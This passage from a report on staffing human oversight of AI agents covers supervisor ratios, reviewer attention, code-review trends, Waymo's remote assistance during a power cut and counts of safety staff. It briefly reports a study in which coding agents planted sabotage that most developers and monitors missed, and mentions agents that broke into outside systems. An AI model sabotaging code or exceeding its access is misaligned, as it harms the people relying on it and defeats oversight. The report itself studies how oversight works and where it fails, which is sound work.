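People who supervise coding agents manage far fewer than the 120 agents per person that the fan-out formula gave for the example company. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 16 employees of a technology company two small software projects, with 20 minutes for the six tasks in each. The participants could run as many agents as they liked. With ordinary tools, they ran an average of 2.3 agents at their busiest moment. With a planning tool and a dashboard that showed which agents were waiting for input, they ran an average of 3.25.

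At those rates, the example company's 500 agents would need about 216 supervisors on duty with ordinary tools and 154 with the dashboard, compared with 7 under the queueing calculation. The gap is large mainly because the example's agents run for nearly 12 hours between interactions, while a coding agent may ask a question within minutes. A fan-out figure for one kind of work therefore doesn't carry over to another, even when both involve AI agents.

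Most participants were fairly new to running agents in parallel, and with six tasks they had little reason to start many. Long and colleagues separately interviewed fourteen more experienced developers, who usually ran two to four sessions. Most had run between three and eight at their peak, although one described handing small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. People chose these numbers themselves, so to find the point at which performance breaks down, researchers would have to assign people two, four or eight agents and compare the results. The aircraft simulation by Cummings and Mitchell doesn't provide that comparison either, since every participant supervised four aircraft.

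The coding experiment also left out reviewing and merging code. It counted finished tasks and running agents, and did not test whether the supervisors would have noticed something wrong. Review is much of the work. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, while an adult reads about 5. An adult would need 64 to 88 minutes to read ten minutes of continuous output.

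Someone supervising three such agents could read only about one-twentieth of what they wrote, even if they spent all their time reading. Real agents pause to run tests and wait for answers, so the true share is higher, but nobody in this position reads everything. The handling time in an estimate for agent supervisors therefore depends mostly on how much of the record the estimator decides they may skip.

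*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three X-ray experiments in which a human worked with a lead agent and several others. The human caught 12% of the other agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26% in the third. Another agent often caught an error before the human could, so these figures are not detection rates. Even so, planners probably shouldn't count on the person in such a team to find most of the mistakes.

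### Trust in the machine's answer

A reviewer who sees an AI system's answer before forming a view may come to agree with it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen, who gave participants pretrial case files with and without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions. The paper also describes an experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

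Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that an agent had put into the code. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. Two-thirds of the failures involved minimal review of the code. The sabotage was deliberate, unlike an ordinary mistake. The developers had no particular reason to expect it, but people at work are not usually suspicious.

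*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) shows that child-welfare call workers didn't always follow their risk-scoring tool, which sometimes displayed the wrong score. They took up around 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed risk, and seem to have used other information to find the serious ones. They took up 57% of the cases that the tool had wrongly placed in its top risk category, a smaller share than of the cases that belonged there. Someone who reads only an AI agent's account of its work lacks the independent information that these workers had about each case.

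An organisation can protect reviewers from the AI's influence by having them reach their own view before they see its answer. The reviewer then does the whole task, so handling time rises to what it would be without AI. If an unaided decision takes 20 minutes and checking the AI's decision takes 5, this safeguard quadruples the staff needed.

Whether a reviewer improves the result depends on how good the AI system is compared with the reviewer. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). They did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39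 to −0.07).

The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, with an effect of −0.27. For tasks in which people created something, such as text or images, the effect was +0.19. That gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Most review work is a choice between fixed options, since a reviewer approves or rejects. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is roughly how an oversight desk works.

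Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more than the type of task. Where people were better, the combination beat both, with an effect of +0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an effect of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, in both of which the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Compared with using the AI alone, having a person decide with its help added 40 errors per 1,000 cases in the hotel task and removed 170 in the bird task.

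The meta-analysis bears on whether a person should review a class of cases at all, which comes before the question of how many reviewers are needed. If the AI is more accurate than the available reviewers, hiring more of them could increase both the workload and the number of errors. There are good reasons not to apply this too literally. The effect sizes measure average performance, so a reviewer who spoils a few routine decisions but stops one disastrous payment would count as lowering performance. The law may also require a person regardless of accuracy. But the experiments used systems from 2023 or earlier, and as AI systems improve, reviewers will probably lower average performance on more tasks.

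### Long watches and time pressure

The experiments help least in setting the length of a shift, which depends on how long a reviewer can concentrate. Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes, Long and colleagues used two 20-minute blocks, and the web-agent sessions lasted an hour, including an interview. These sessions were too short to show how well a reviewer concentrates in the sixth hour of a night shift.

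Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They describe reduced vigilance, "approval fatigue" in people who answer one permission request after another, and a gradual loss of skill in those who no longer do the underlying work. They link this to an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which a more capable system leaves its operator less practised and less prepared to take over. Theirs is a position paper with no measurements of its own. The loss of skill would also develop over months, so a study with only one session per participant could not detect it.

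Their proposed remedies include rotation policies and training in how to recognise fatigue. Rotation can require more staff. If the oversight desk limited each person to 30 minutes of case review per hour, it would need 14 people on duty instead of 7, or about 72 employees instead of 36, unless the people who were resting could do other useful work. A 45-minute limit would require 10 people on duty and 51 employees. The two estimates differ by 21 employees, and the short experiments give no grounds for choosing between the limits.

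Time pressure is almost as poorly measured. None of these experiments with human reviewers compared a tight deadline with a generous one. The nearest equivalent is *Counting the Bandages*, in which AI reviewers could make only a fixed number of lookups to check a faulty draft. They caught none of the faults with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The first lookup added about four times as many detections as each later one did on average. If human reviewers behaved similarly, a department that cut handling time by two-thirds, from nine checks to three, would lose about half its detections while its backlog looked much better. The experiment used only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, and its faults were planted, whereas real faults may not be findable however many lookups are allowed.

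### Whether better tools or training remove the limit

Poor tools are often blamed for results like these, and the experiment with the new interface for the web agent tests that explanation. The interface shortened the average review by 5%, and by 15% when people correctly identified a wrong answer. They caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, the same number as with the standard display. Their confidence in the answers they wrongly accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, above their confidence when they caught a fault. With 12 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. On this evidence, a planner could slightly reduce the estimated handling time but should keep the same estimate for the share of faults caught.

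The coding dashboard had a similar result. It raised the number of agents each person ran by about 40%, which would reduce the number of supervisors by 29%, but participants did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. Yan also let 35 people set rules in advance for categories of action, such as spending money or deleting files. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but total time, including setup, was not reliably lower, and the group blocked only 40% of the actions that went too far. Most people had told the system to ask them each time, and when it did, they approved two-thirds of those actions. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

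Tools helped more where reviewers had a definite list of things to verify. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a test of software for people who check whether a debt-collection case meets the requirements for a court to rule against a defendant who has not responded. With the software, reviewers were 6% more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. The time saved means roughly a quarter fewer staff, without the loss of quality that usually comes with working faster. However, assessing an agent's choice of source or its estimate of a missing price is a matter of judgement, unlike checking whether a debtor's address is in the documents.

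Choosing a different AI system can reduce review work about as much as giving reviewers better software. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) evaluated 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit cases and calculated what share of each system's work a clinician would have to review to reach 76% reliability. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. The first would need review of 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%, so the slightly less accurate system would need about a quarter less review. The amount of review depends on how well the organisation can tell which answers are likely to be wrong. The result concerns the escalation rate, and the study did not set out to measure how well clinicians review.

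The evidence for training is weaker, mostly because researchers have seldom given people a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study had one session of 30 trials, with no practice, and did not tell participants which of their decisions were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. Human–AI combinations performed 0.34 standard deviations better in those conditions, with a 95% credible interval from −0.01 to 0.69.

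The pattern was clearer in studies where the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an effect of −0.31. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, though its interval included zero. Plausibly, explanations mainly persuade people until they have seen some turn out to be wrong. Berger and colleagues stress that the result is correlational, since no study in the set gave feedback to only some of its participants.

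Reviewers at work often lack this kind of feedback too, because a fault they miss may not come to light for months, or at all. Their employer would have to provide it, for instance by going over old cases whose outcomes are known or by planting test faults. Spending an hour a week on this would come out of the 1,700 productive hours and raise the number of staff needed by less than 3%. That is much less staff time than a second reviewer on every case would take, but these studies don't show whether the feedback would improve detection.

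## Measurements from deployed systems

In an experiment, researchers decide how many cases each person reviews, but an organisation whose reviewers fall behind can check fewer cases or check them less closely. Either choice can make a team look large enough, so the number of reviewers means little without the share of the work they check.

### Code review at one software company

The most detailed record comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can check before they go in. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and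 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

| Measure | Change over the period |
|---|---|
| Pull requests, whole company | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 2.0 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% to 68% |
| Share with a human review that included a written comment | 39% to 21% |
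| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% to 84% |

Total volume grew faster than output per developer because the company also had more active developers, about 1.5 times as many (3.1 divided by 2.09). The number of reviewers grew by the same factor, which makes sense where developers review each other's code. But the review work grew with both the number of developers and the output of each. A company that plans its review capacity as a fixed share of its engineers will therefore fall behind by roughly the amount that AI raises their output.

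The company made up the difference mostly by moving review to software. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. At that commenting rate, the company would have needed nearly twice as many reviewers as it had in April 2026 to keep written comments on 39% of pull requests. The number of reviewers had risen by half, but meeting the old standard would have required it to triple.

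Review also became slower. After adjusting for size, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a final decision than the same developer's other pull requests that month. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues think reviewers were more engaged with this code, and see little sign that authors had to redo more of it. The 20% is an increase in elapsed time, which may be mostly waiting, so planners can't use it as an increase in handling time.

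The company's overall figures hid a continuing delay in human review. The slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours at the worst point in 2025, and this figure then fell because more pull requests skipped the queue for human review. Among those that received a human review with comments, the equivalent figure rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026.

The effect on quality is less clear. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. After adjusting for how busy developers were, He and colleagues found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than with a new feature there. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality but much weaker evidence against slow damage, because these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that is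 becoming harder to maintain. The company may have cut only unnecessary review, or the cuts may cause problems later.

The company was also unusually well suited to AI tools, because it had many new codebases and no limits on spending per developer. He and colleagues consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Under their strictest controls, AI use accounted for output about 1.5 times as high, and company-wide trends accounted for the rest of the increase. Reviewers have to handle the whole increase regardless of its cause, but another company that adopts the same tools shouldn't assume its review load will triple.

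### Open-source projects and approval rates

Public code repositories show a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for much of it.

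The rate fell below 30% among contributors whom the paper classes as "fleet operators". It was already only about 50% for this group in early 2024, before the paper's methods could detect any AI-written pull requests, so part of the difference comes from how these people or their projects already worked. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with an AI closed without explicit review. Projects approved these pull requests faster and with less scrutiny when they came from developers with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members, the reverse of the pattern for human-only work.

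The evidence on how much effort each review takes is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of rounds did not change. If the first result applies, planners would need to budget somewhat more time per change, but an error of 12% is small compared with a threefold change in volume.

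Reviewers approve most of what they see. At the software company, the share of pull requests that developers eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, and AI-authored ones were about as likely to be merged as others. Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share that nobody commented on rose from roughly 56% to 69%.

Approval rates like these are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and five are harmful. A reviewer who stops exactly those five has an approval rate of 95%. A reviewer who rejects five at random has the same rate but will usually stop none of the harmful ones. A manager can't tell from the rate alone whether the agent needs less supervision or the reviewers have stopped reading.

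### How developers oversee their own agents

Repository records cover only the end of the process. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about what they do before, during and after an agent's work. Before the agent began the task, developers set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and many then worked out a plan with it and split the task into small parts. They rarely watched the agent while it ran and did most of their checking afterwards.

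The basic staffing formula usually counts only the final review. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes on a plan and 5 minutes reviewing the result, then twice finds a fault and asks the agent to fix it. Interviewees said they had to review all the code again after each fix because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. The two repeat reviews add 10 minutes, for a total of 25, five times the length of a single review. These times are invented, but the sequence of steps comes from the interviews, and it suggests that timing only the final reviews would seriously underestimate the work.

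People checked much more thoroughly when the stakes were higher. One developer who worked on a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Many relied on shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that code was correct, or reading the agent's plan instead of its work. They tended to trust the agent when they didn't know a programming language or library well. One released a feature in a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding the code "looked legit", a check that an employer's records would show as a full human review.

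Dhanorkar and colleagues held the interviews in July and August 2025, and twelve of the participants worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The participants gave agents fairly small tasks, which probably explains why they saw little need to monitor them. Agents can now work for much longer on their own, so the finding about monitoring may already be out of date. The sample is too small to estimate how common each habit is, but it shows that "a developer reviewed it" can mean anything from a line-by-line reading to a glance at test results.

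### Remote staff per robotaxi

Remote assistance for robotaxis is closer to the oversight desk in the queueing examples. A vehicle that needs help deciding how to proceed sends a request to a human agent, who answers and then takes the next request from any vehicle in the fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles.

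The ratio of 43 vehicles per agent counts agents on duty. At the relief factor of 5.1, filling 70 posts takes about 357 employees, or one for every eight vehicles. A planner who assumed 43 vehicles per employee would therefore hire a fifth of the staff required. The fleet figure probably includes vehicles that are charging or under repair, in which case each agent covers fewer than 43 vehicles on the road.

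Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 agents on duty at all hours takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or at most 1.8 minutes per ride. Agents spend some of that time waiting for requests, so they spend less time helping, but nobody outside the company can say how much less. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

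The companies' replies do give details of shifts. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) describes 12-hour shifts for the people who assist Aurora's driverless trucks, alternating between three and four working days. Tesla's operators typically spend 7.5 hours of a shift at their desks and work no more than five days in a row. If both companies lose the same proportion of time to leave, sickness and training as in the earlier examples, a post staffed around the clock needs about 4.9 employees on Aurora's schedule and 5.5 on Tesla's. The true difference is smaller, because Aurora's 12 hours include breaks that someone has to cover.

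Waymo's reply also shows how much work the ratio leaves out. The 70 include the specialists who respond to collisions and deal with the police, but not the mechanics, cleaners, depot staff and security guards. Waymo says its remote agents are a relatively small portion of the staff who support the vehicles. About half the agents are in the Philippines, where vendor companies help oversee them, so a count based on Waymo's own payroll could miss many of them.

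Waymo also states in its reply that in the vast majority of cases, the vehicle resolves its question before an agent answers. This matters for the workload calculation because these requests leave the queue without an agent's help, which keeps it short on an ordinary day. Waymo reports that requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved and expects staffing to change accordingly, so the ratio of one to 43 is unlikely to hold for long.

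Regulators can set a very different ratio. According to a commentary on Waymo's figures reproduced on the website Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, but have since loosened the rule. This account is second-hand and doesn't date the change. At one operator for every three vehicles, Waymo's fleet would need 1,000 people on duty and about 5,100 employees. A legal minimum like this reflects the regulator's caution, and possibly concerns about jobs, so it doesn't show how often vehicles need help.

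### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests". The resulting backlog delayed answers, and some vehicles added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and brought the vehicles back to its depots in waves.

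The company's account therefore confirms the reports that many vehicles sent requests for help at once, but it doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the queue. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo repeated the explanation to the state regulator in January without saying how many vehicles had stalled. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials at a city hearing in March cited Waymo records of nearly 1,600 stoppages that lasted at least two minutes.

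No one would expect this backlog from Waymo's normal figures. The company says its agents answer requests in seconds on average. If each request took 30 seconds of an agent's time, 70 agents could answer 8,400 an hour, several times the number of long stoppages during the whole outage. Either there were far more requests than stoppages, or each request took much longer than usual, or only some of the agents could handle them. The last is plausible because Waymo sends each request only to someone certified for that type. The company may also have had fewer than 70 agents on duty in December. In any case, the average workload on a normal day was a poor guide to the staff needed during the outage.

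The surge also affected a second desk, Waymo's hotline for emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* describes a dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold. An organisation that calculated the staff for each desk separately, and expected each to lend people to the other in a crisis, would have found both overloaded at once.

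Adding agents might not have cleared the streets proportionally faster. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free particular vehicles first. Queueing models treat each case as separate, and an agent who helps one vehicle at a time may not see that the vehicle in front is blocking it.

People outside the company did some of the work. San Francisco told the state regulator about three events in which autonomous vehicles directly affected the fire department's response. At the March hearing, Waymo and city officials agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to remove disabled vehicles, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The city paid for the hours those crews spent, and the ratio of one to 43 excludes this incident-response labour.

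Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the vehicles. Waymo's first announced remedy was nevertheless a software update, which tells vehicles about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of confirmation requests in the next outage, but it also means people will check fewer decisions in conditions unusual enough that Waymo had wanted confirmation.

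Another operator, Zoox, said in its reply to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are, and can call in more people, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of available robotaxis. Reducing the number of robotaxis directly limits demand for remote help, much like pausing AI agents during a surge, as discussed with the queueing models. It works best when done early, because a vehicle that has already stopped in a junction still needs help.

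### Reviewing conversations in a chat service

Chat services have far more users than either of these cases, and human reviewers see almost none of their conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

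Reviewing one conversation for each of them, at an assumed five minutes per conversation, would take 100,000 hours a week. At an average of 32.7 productive hours per person a week, the service would need about 3,060 full-time staff. This calculation illustrates the scale of the task, and OpenAI has not presented it as a plan.

The estimate is sensitive to nearly all of its assumptions. A share of 0.10% would require about 2,040 staff, and 0.20% about 4,080. Allowing fifteen minutes per conversation, which may be more realistic for deciding whether someone is in danger, would require about 9,200. OpenAI's percentage also counts users, not conversations, and a person in distress may have several such conversations in a week. Two per user would double the original estimate.

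Detection errors could matter just as much. The calculation assumes that software finds exactly the right conversations. If it also wrongly flagged 0.15% of the other users, the queue would double to 2.4 million people a week and half of the reviewers' time would go to false alarms. Such a small error rate would have this effect because the group the software is looking for is also only one or two users in a thousand.

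Ordinary variation in arrivals, by contrast, would add little to the total. The average load requires about 595 people on duty, and the square-root rule adds 24, or 4%. This assumes that any reviewer can take any conversation. In practice the service would have to divide the work by language, and even a language with few speakers would need about five employees for each post staffed around the clock.

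The timing of the review also matters, because a person who reads the conversation the next day might help improve the system but could do little for someone who was in danger that night. To intervene, a service would need clinically trained reviewers who could respond within minutes and had some way to reach the user. Social-media moderation is only a partial precedent, because its staff mostly decide whether to remove a post. The figure of 3,060 covers only reading time.

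### Why the ratios don't transfer

Put side by side, the three cases differ by several orders of magnitude, mostly because they count different things.

| Case | Staff ratio | What reaches a person | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | No dedicated reviewers; their number grew half as fast as the work | 68% of pull requests | Not measured |
| Waymo | 1 on duty per 43 vehicles, or about 1 employee per 8 | Requests from the vehicle, most of which it resolves first | Seconds |
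| Chat service (arithmetic) | 1 employee per 260,000 weekly users | One conversation for each user with signs of suicidal planning | 5 minutes, assumed |

A company with 500 coding agents using Waymo's ratio would have 12 people on duty, compared with the 154 to 216 calculated earlier from Long and colleagues' coding experiment. Applying the chat ratio to Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides would give one and a half employees. Each ratio is reasonable for its own case, but neither of these results is useful.

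Vehicles, coding agents and chat users generate different numbers of cases per hour, and the cases take different amounts of time to handle. A ratio of staff to machines depends on both quantities and on how much the organisation chooses to review. Waymo's vehicles automatically request help, the software company used to have people review nearly everything, and the chat calculation depends on a separate detector. If the software company used its coding agents to select which changes needed a reviewer, its ratio could look as good as Waymo's within a week, even if the agents had not improved.

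The consequences of a late answer also differ. A pull request can wait until the next day, and a robotaxi can often pull over, although many may stop in the road, as happened during the power cut. An agent with access to payments or computer networks may do harm while its case waits for review, as agents that broke into outside systems did. An organisation that can tolerate a day's delay can keep its reviewers busy nearly all the time, while one that needs an answer in seconds has to pay people to be idle much of the time.

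A planner could still learn from the robotaxi companies if they published the number of requests per vehicle-hour and the time an agent spends on each, both for ordinary days and for the power cut. Another organisation could then substitute its own volumes and estimate how much demand its staff could handle. Waymo's reply indicates that it already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, and that it treats the figures as trade secrets.

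## Surveys and counts of safety staff, governance staff and auditors

AI developers disclose little about their staff, just as robotaxi companies disclose little about requests for help. Outsiders have therefore counted people from public profiles, surveyed members of professional associations and tallied job advertisements. The results are easy to misread because some figures are for current staff, some are for vacancies, and some are for the number of people respondents think they need.

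### Safety staff at AI laboratories

The best-known count comes from a newspaper column, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to give Olson staff figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people whose work includes aligning AI with human values, keeping it secure or protecting users' mental health. According to the version of the column in Mint, it identified 373 people doing this work full time, or about 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees.

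Glass.ai's search could overcount or undercount staff. It included bug bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts, whom many employers would leave out of their headcount. It also tried to include people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", but their public profiles often don't show what work they do.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none offered a better figure. Anthropic said that safety work was spread across its key teams, and that the estimate of 119 safety staff at the company "materially understates" the true number. Only the companies could say how many of the other 10,600 or so employees at the four laboratories also worked mainly on safety, but if 5% did, the total would be about 900, or 2.4 times the published figure.

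A narrower definition gives much smaller numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the whole field of technical AI safety research at 604 FTE, with 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Glass.ai's total, excluding Anthropic's 119, is 254 people across those two companies and xAI. xAI's staff and growth between the two counts explain some of the difference, but most of it probably arises because the first count covers research teams and Glass.ai's covers anyone with safety-related duties.

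Even within one count, it is hard to decide whose work to include. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the research centre CFI at 25 FTE, but a reader who works there commented that perhaps a quarter of its work was specifically relevant, which would reduce the entry to about 6. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety, compared with more than 20,000 working on artificial general intelligence. Glass.ai found nearly 400 safety staff at four companies alone.

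None of these figures is a count of oversight staff. They may include alignment researchers who never review a live case, and engineers who supervise Claude's work for half the day are probably counted as ordinary engineers. Dividing the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform by the company's 119 safety staff gives 252 agents per person, but this ratio doesn't measure fan-out, the number of agents each person actually supervises.

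### Governance staff

Companies that use AI also employ people to write AI policies, keep inventories of systems and check legal compliance. Some of these staff carry out oversight or internal checks as well. The main surveys of this group come from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 77% of organisations said they were working on AI governance, rising to over 85% among those that use AI. The IAPP produced the report with Credo AI, which sells governance software.

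The 77% figure is a share of organisations, so it can't be converted into a headcount. A bank with a team of 40 and a small firm whose lawyer spends one afternoon a week on AI policy would each count once.

The sample also limits what the IAPP's surveys can show about employers in general. The IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025) is based on a 74-question survey of the association's own members, conducted between April and June 2025, which drew more than 600 replies from 45 countries and territories. A random sample of 600 would have a sampling error of at most about four percentage points. But members of a privacy association tend to work for organisations that already employ someone to handle compliance, and those who finish 74 questions are probably the more engaged members. More replies from the same membership would not correct this bias.

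The IAPP also made a much larger prediction in an article written while the EU AI Act was still a draft, that "hundreds of thousands of AI governance professionals will be demanded in short order". The article contains no calculation, date or definition of a professional. In it, the IAPP estimates that the worldwide shortage of privacy staff is probably in the tens of thousands, but the AI figure is for total demand, so it can't be derived from that estimate. The IAPP also has an interest in the growth of the profession, and it uses the article to argue for credentials and for laws that recognise them.

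"Hundreds of thousands" could still be a fair estimate of the number of people with AI governance duties, even if it is too high as an estimate of full-time work. The article suggests retraining people in privacy, cybersecurity and similar fields, and many of them would presumably keep their existing duties. ISACA, an association for technology auditors and risk staff, reports in its *State of Privacy 2026* that the median privacy team among its respondents has five people, down from eight a year earlier, though part of the fall may come from a different mix of respondents. If 100,000 teams of five each gave a tenth of their time to AI governance, 500,000 people would have AI governance duties, but their work would add up to only 50,000 full-time equivalents (FTE), all taken from privacy work.

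Vanta's *The AI governance confidence gap* (2026) reports that European companies advertise one AI governance job for every seven jobs building AI, and that fewer than three in ten of the governance advertisements mention the AI Act. Vanta sells compliance software and took the figures from a study by Axipro, another compliance vendor, so both companies gain if readers conclude that governance is understaffed.

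A ratio of job advertisements also differs from a ratio of staff. A company with 100 builders and 20 governance staff might advertise 35 builder jobs in a year, because it is expanding and builders change employers often, but only five governance jobs. The ratio of governance to builder jobs would then be one to seven in its advertisements and one to five on its payroll. The advertisement ratio also leaves out people who add governance to an existing job, which the IAPP expects many people to do.

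### What ISC2's workforce gap measured

Incident responders belong mostly to the cybersecurity profession, for which much longer data series exist. The most quoted figure was the "workforce gap" from ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals. In the 2024 edition, quoted by Government Technology, ISC2 combined the shortages that respondents reported in their own teams with an estimate of the workforce's size and other data. It put the gap at 4,763,963 people, 19.1% more than in 2023, though no survey of opinions can be that precise.

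ITPro's *Cyber workforce growth slows as tight budgets hit hiring targets* reports that ISC2 put the security workforce needed worldwide at 10.2 million. Subtracting the gap of 4.8 million leaves about 5.4 million people in post, so the average organisation would need almost 90% more security staff than it had. A team of ten would have to grow to nearly 19. The estimate depends heavily on what respondents regard as adequate. If a team of 15 would be enough, the same proportion worldwide would reduce the gap to 2.7 million.

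ISC2 calculated the gap by subtracting the number of people in post from the number respondents judged were needed. The gap therefore included posts that employers hadn't funded, which a count of vacancies leaves out. For the benefits office in the first section, this method would give a gap of 2.8 FTE, although the office has only one vacancy.

Budgets explain much of this difference. In the 2025 survey, 33% of respondents said their organisations lacked the money to staff security adequately, and 29% said they couldn't afford people with the skills they needed, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Cybersecurity Skills Gaps Now Outpace Headcount Shortages, ISC2 Workforce Study Finds*. The 4.8 million was therefore not a count of vacancies, and someone who trained for the profession believing it was could have found employers who agreed that they needed more people but had no post to offer.

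ISC2 no longer publishes the estimate. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) attributes this to respondents in 2024 and 2025 ranking the need for critical skills above the need for more people. MeriTalk's *ISC2 Report Cyber Experts Say They Need Skills More Than Headcount* describes the omission as the first time the association had declined to give a figure. The annual survey had more than 16,000 respondents, so a small sample was not the reason.

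Headcount still matters despite this change of emphasis, because skills affect handling time. Twelve incidents a year at 500 hours each need 3.5 FTE, as calculated earlier. If less experienced responders took 750 hours per incident, the same incidents would need 5.3 FTE. A manager could describe that difference as a skills shortage or as a shortage of almost two people.

CyberSeek, a US project that tracks cybersecurity jobs, counts job advertisements. For the year to April 2025, CyberSeek (2025) lists 238,516 postings in "Protection and Defense", the category that includes incident response, and 19,525 in "Investigation". It warns that categories may overlap, so planners can't simply add them. It calculates that the supply of workers meets 74% of demand, whereas on ISC2's 2024 figures, people in post made up only about 53% of the staff needed worldwide. The two cover different places, but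 ISC2's figure would look worse even for the same employers, because it relies on opinions about need, while an advertisement generally requires a budget. Neither source separates AI incidents from ordinary ones.

### The supply of independent evaluators

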